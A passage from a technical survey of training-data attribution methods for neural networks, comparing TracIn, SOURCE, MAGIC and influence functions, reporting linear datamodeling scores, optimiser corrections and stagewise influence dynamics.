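| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The first row shows that following the path helps little without the curvature. SOURCE also scored highest on every other task, including fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2, except for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

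SOURCE had its clearest advantage in settings where the classical derivation applies least. In one test, networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In another, networks trained first on digits rotated by four different angles and then on digits at a fifth angle, and the test measured how the first set of data affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so Bae and colleagues had to pool the data. SOURCE applied to one run usually beat the other methods even when they were averaged over ten runs.

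### MAGIC and the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the backward sum exactly. Their method saves some intermediate states and recomputes the rest as needed, so memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

They also changed the question by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that training on the same data always gives the same model. This removes seed noise from the test and makes a perfect score possible. They then repeated the run with random subsets of the training data removed and compared the results with the predictions.

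With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for a ResNet-9, while the best earlier method scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97, and EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of EK-FAC and TRAK were off by more than a factor of ten.

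Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, found similar accuracy in a follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). For a ResNet-9, the score averaged 0.91 over ten seeds when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

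A plain sum of one score per example predicted almost exactly how removing 500 of the 50,000 training images would affect a particular network. These results contradict the belief that deep networks are too nonlinear for attribution to work. Datamodels had already shown that such sums can work, but only for the average over random seeds. The poor results of earlier influence estimates must therefore come largely from how they approximate the derivative, at least when the change to the data is small.

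The comparison favours MAGIC because, with the seed fixed, the retrained outputs include effects peculiar to one run, which a method that doesn't follow that run has little chance of predicting. For the same reason, a high score doesn't mean that an example would matter as much in a run with another seed. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds to estimate influence across runs, which multiplies the computation. The test also uses random subsets, so it is a weaker check on whether the few highest scores are correct.

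MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that one can often find a smooth variant, though this may take work. It is simpler to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method leaves out the data from those steps. The smoothness requirement may explain why their results look so much better than those of Schioppa and colleagues, who found that runs with slightly different weights drift apart exponentially.

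The table compares what the three methods require.

| Method | Record of the run | Effect of later steps | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | Ignored | Gradients of all training examples at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints in the tests | Averaged within segments | About six times that of EK-FAC influence at the last checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly | Exact | Three to five training runs for every query |

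For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC and TRAK take 20 to 100 times as long. With many queries MAGIC becomes slower than the other two, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of queries while theirs hardly grows. MAGIC therefore suits problems with a single quantity to explain. For example, *GUILD* (2026) uses it to estimate how each demonstration affects the performance of a system that learns by imitation, and to decide which demonstrations to collect.

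Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to score many queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries, so they ran a small number of combinations and estimated the individual scores from the results. With 50 passes for 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for the language model. With 100 passes, it rose to 0.45 and 0.55. This is better than using the passes to score only 50 or 100 of the queries, but it loses much of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive.

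### Where the errors come from

Most methods that follow the training path are less exact than MAGIC. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors in these methods. They distinguish errors caused by a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, by approximations such as the straight-line extrapolation, and by the hardware. They found the hardware errors to be small.

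The largest mismatch was the optimiser. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, as in the derivation above, but most modern models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each parameter's step. Removing an example changes these averages as well as the current gradient, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a recursion that includes this effect.

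To test it, they removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and correlated the predicted and actual changes in loss. The table gives rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
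| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Correcting the formula for the optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the straight-line extrapolation, which is less accurate for larger steps and produces errors that accumulate over the rest of the run. At all three learning rates they tested on MNIST, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch was used shortly before the end of training. This agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence predictions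 become less accurate as training continues.

MAGIC also extrapolates in a straight line, yet it predicted the outcome of whole runs. Its smooth training routines may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is error in the curvature estimate. The method that Deng and colleagues extended estimates the curvature at each step from training gradients computed with the true labels, and this estimate can be far too small. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and their measure of the remaining error doesn't separate the error due to the curvature estimate from the error due to extrapolation.

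This fading affects how to choose training data. Deng and colleagues picked examples during training by predicting their effect a certain number of steps ahead. On MNIST, predicting 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. Predicting further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error.

### Influence that changes during training

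A single score per example also doesn't show when the example mattered. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. While it learns the first distinction, the training example "dog" helps it with "sparrow", because both are animals. When it moves on to telling mammals from birds, "dog" starts to make it worse at "sparrow".

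To measure this, they used the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues, which measures how two losses vary together under random movements of the parameters. Retraining without "dog" and tracking the losses over time gave a similar pattern. They also removed examples during short periods only, which did the most damage at the peak of the measured influence.

Peaks are likely when a network is about to move from one kind of solution to another. If the random movements reach both solutions, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance of two losses contains the extra term

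p(1 − p) × (difference in the first loss) × (difference in the second loss)

where each difference is between the average losses under the two solutions. The term is largest when the solutions are equally likely, and it can outweigh the influence within each solution and reverse the sign. This argument describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary training is still a gap in the theory.

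They found similar changes in Pythia language models. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but the two began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. Tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to influence each other more after about 128 steps, and this influence peaked around step 30,000. Other researchers had seen the mechanism for copying such patterns form and later weaken at about the same times. In a separate experiment, giving these patterns more weight just as the mechanism began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

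Methods such as TracIn and SOURCE add up a training example's contributions over the whole run, so an early benefit and a later harm can cancel. A total near zero may correctly predict that removing the example would hardly change the final model, but it can hide an important change that the example caused earlier in training.

Locating the right steps is also easier than locating the right examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a language model trains on its own attempts at a task. Attribution methods identified the relevant training steps at 4.1 to 4.9 times the chance rate, but so did a control that ranked steps only by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour in question. The methods found steps in which the model learned something, but did not show which attempts taught it the behaviour.

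### The trained model as a random draw

MAGIC holds the randomness of training fixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat a trained model as one random draw from a distribution that depends on the training data, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example.

There are several ways to measure that difference. Suppose half of all training runs give a query a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 3, and that without a certain example the losses would be 0 and 4. The mean is 2 in both cases, so the example has no influence on the mean, but removing it doubles the standard deviation. The linear datamodeling score would not detect this because it is based on the average output. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example mainly shifted the average prediction, while removing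 the one next to it made the predictions much more uncertain. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal should make a network's output vary less between runs, and the output did vary less when they retrained without those images.

To estimate the new distribution without retraining, they train several models on the full data, use unrolling to predict how each model's output would change, and add that change to the output. For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, this brought the outputs closer to those of retrained networks, both on average and as whole distributions.

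For long runs, the influence formula can replace unrolling in this procedure. The table of factors showed why this works when the curvature is constant. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that it also works without convexity, but only under several conditions, some of which ordinary training meets only roughly.

The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 0.1/k at step k satisfies this, but a constant rate doesn't, and real training stops after a finite number of steps. In the concrete experiment, the two methods agreed better when the steps were smaller. The run must also settle at a local minimum, which the ResNet in which Schioppa and colleagues found strongly negative curvature had not done.

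Other conditions concern the minimum itself. Some curvatures there may be zero, but the rest can't come arbitrarily close to zero, which is hard to check in a large network with many nearly flat directions. The example's gradient must have no component along the perfectly flat directions, or its effect would keep growing. This holds automatically if the flatness comes from a symmetry of the network, such as the ability to rescale two sets of weights without changing any output. Runs that start near a minimum must also converge to one quickly enough. These conditions are much weaker than convexity, but nobody has verified them for a large language model.

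The formula leaves out the component along the flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. This component hardly mattered in the concrete network, because the query's gradient was almost zero in those directions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derived the formula without following the training steps. They assumed that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as loss rises. When nearly all of the probability lies at the lowest loss, a small change in an example's weight produces a new distribution, which shifting each set of parameters by the influence formula reproduces at least as well as any other smooth shift. This result requires the example's loss to be the same at every global minimum, so it does not cover a network with two equally good solutions of which only one fits the example well. In such a network, removing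 the example could change how often training ends at each solution.
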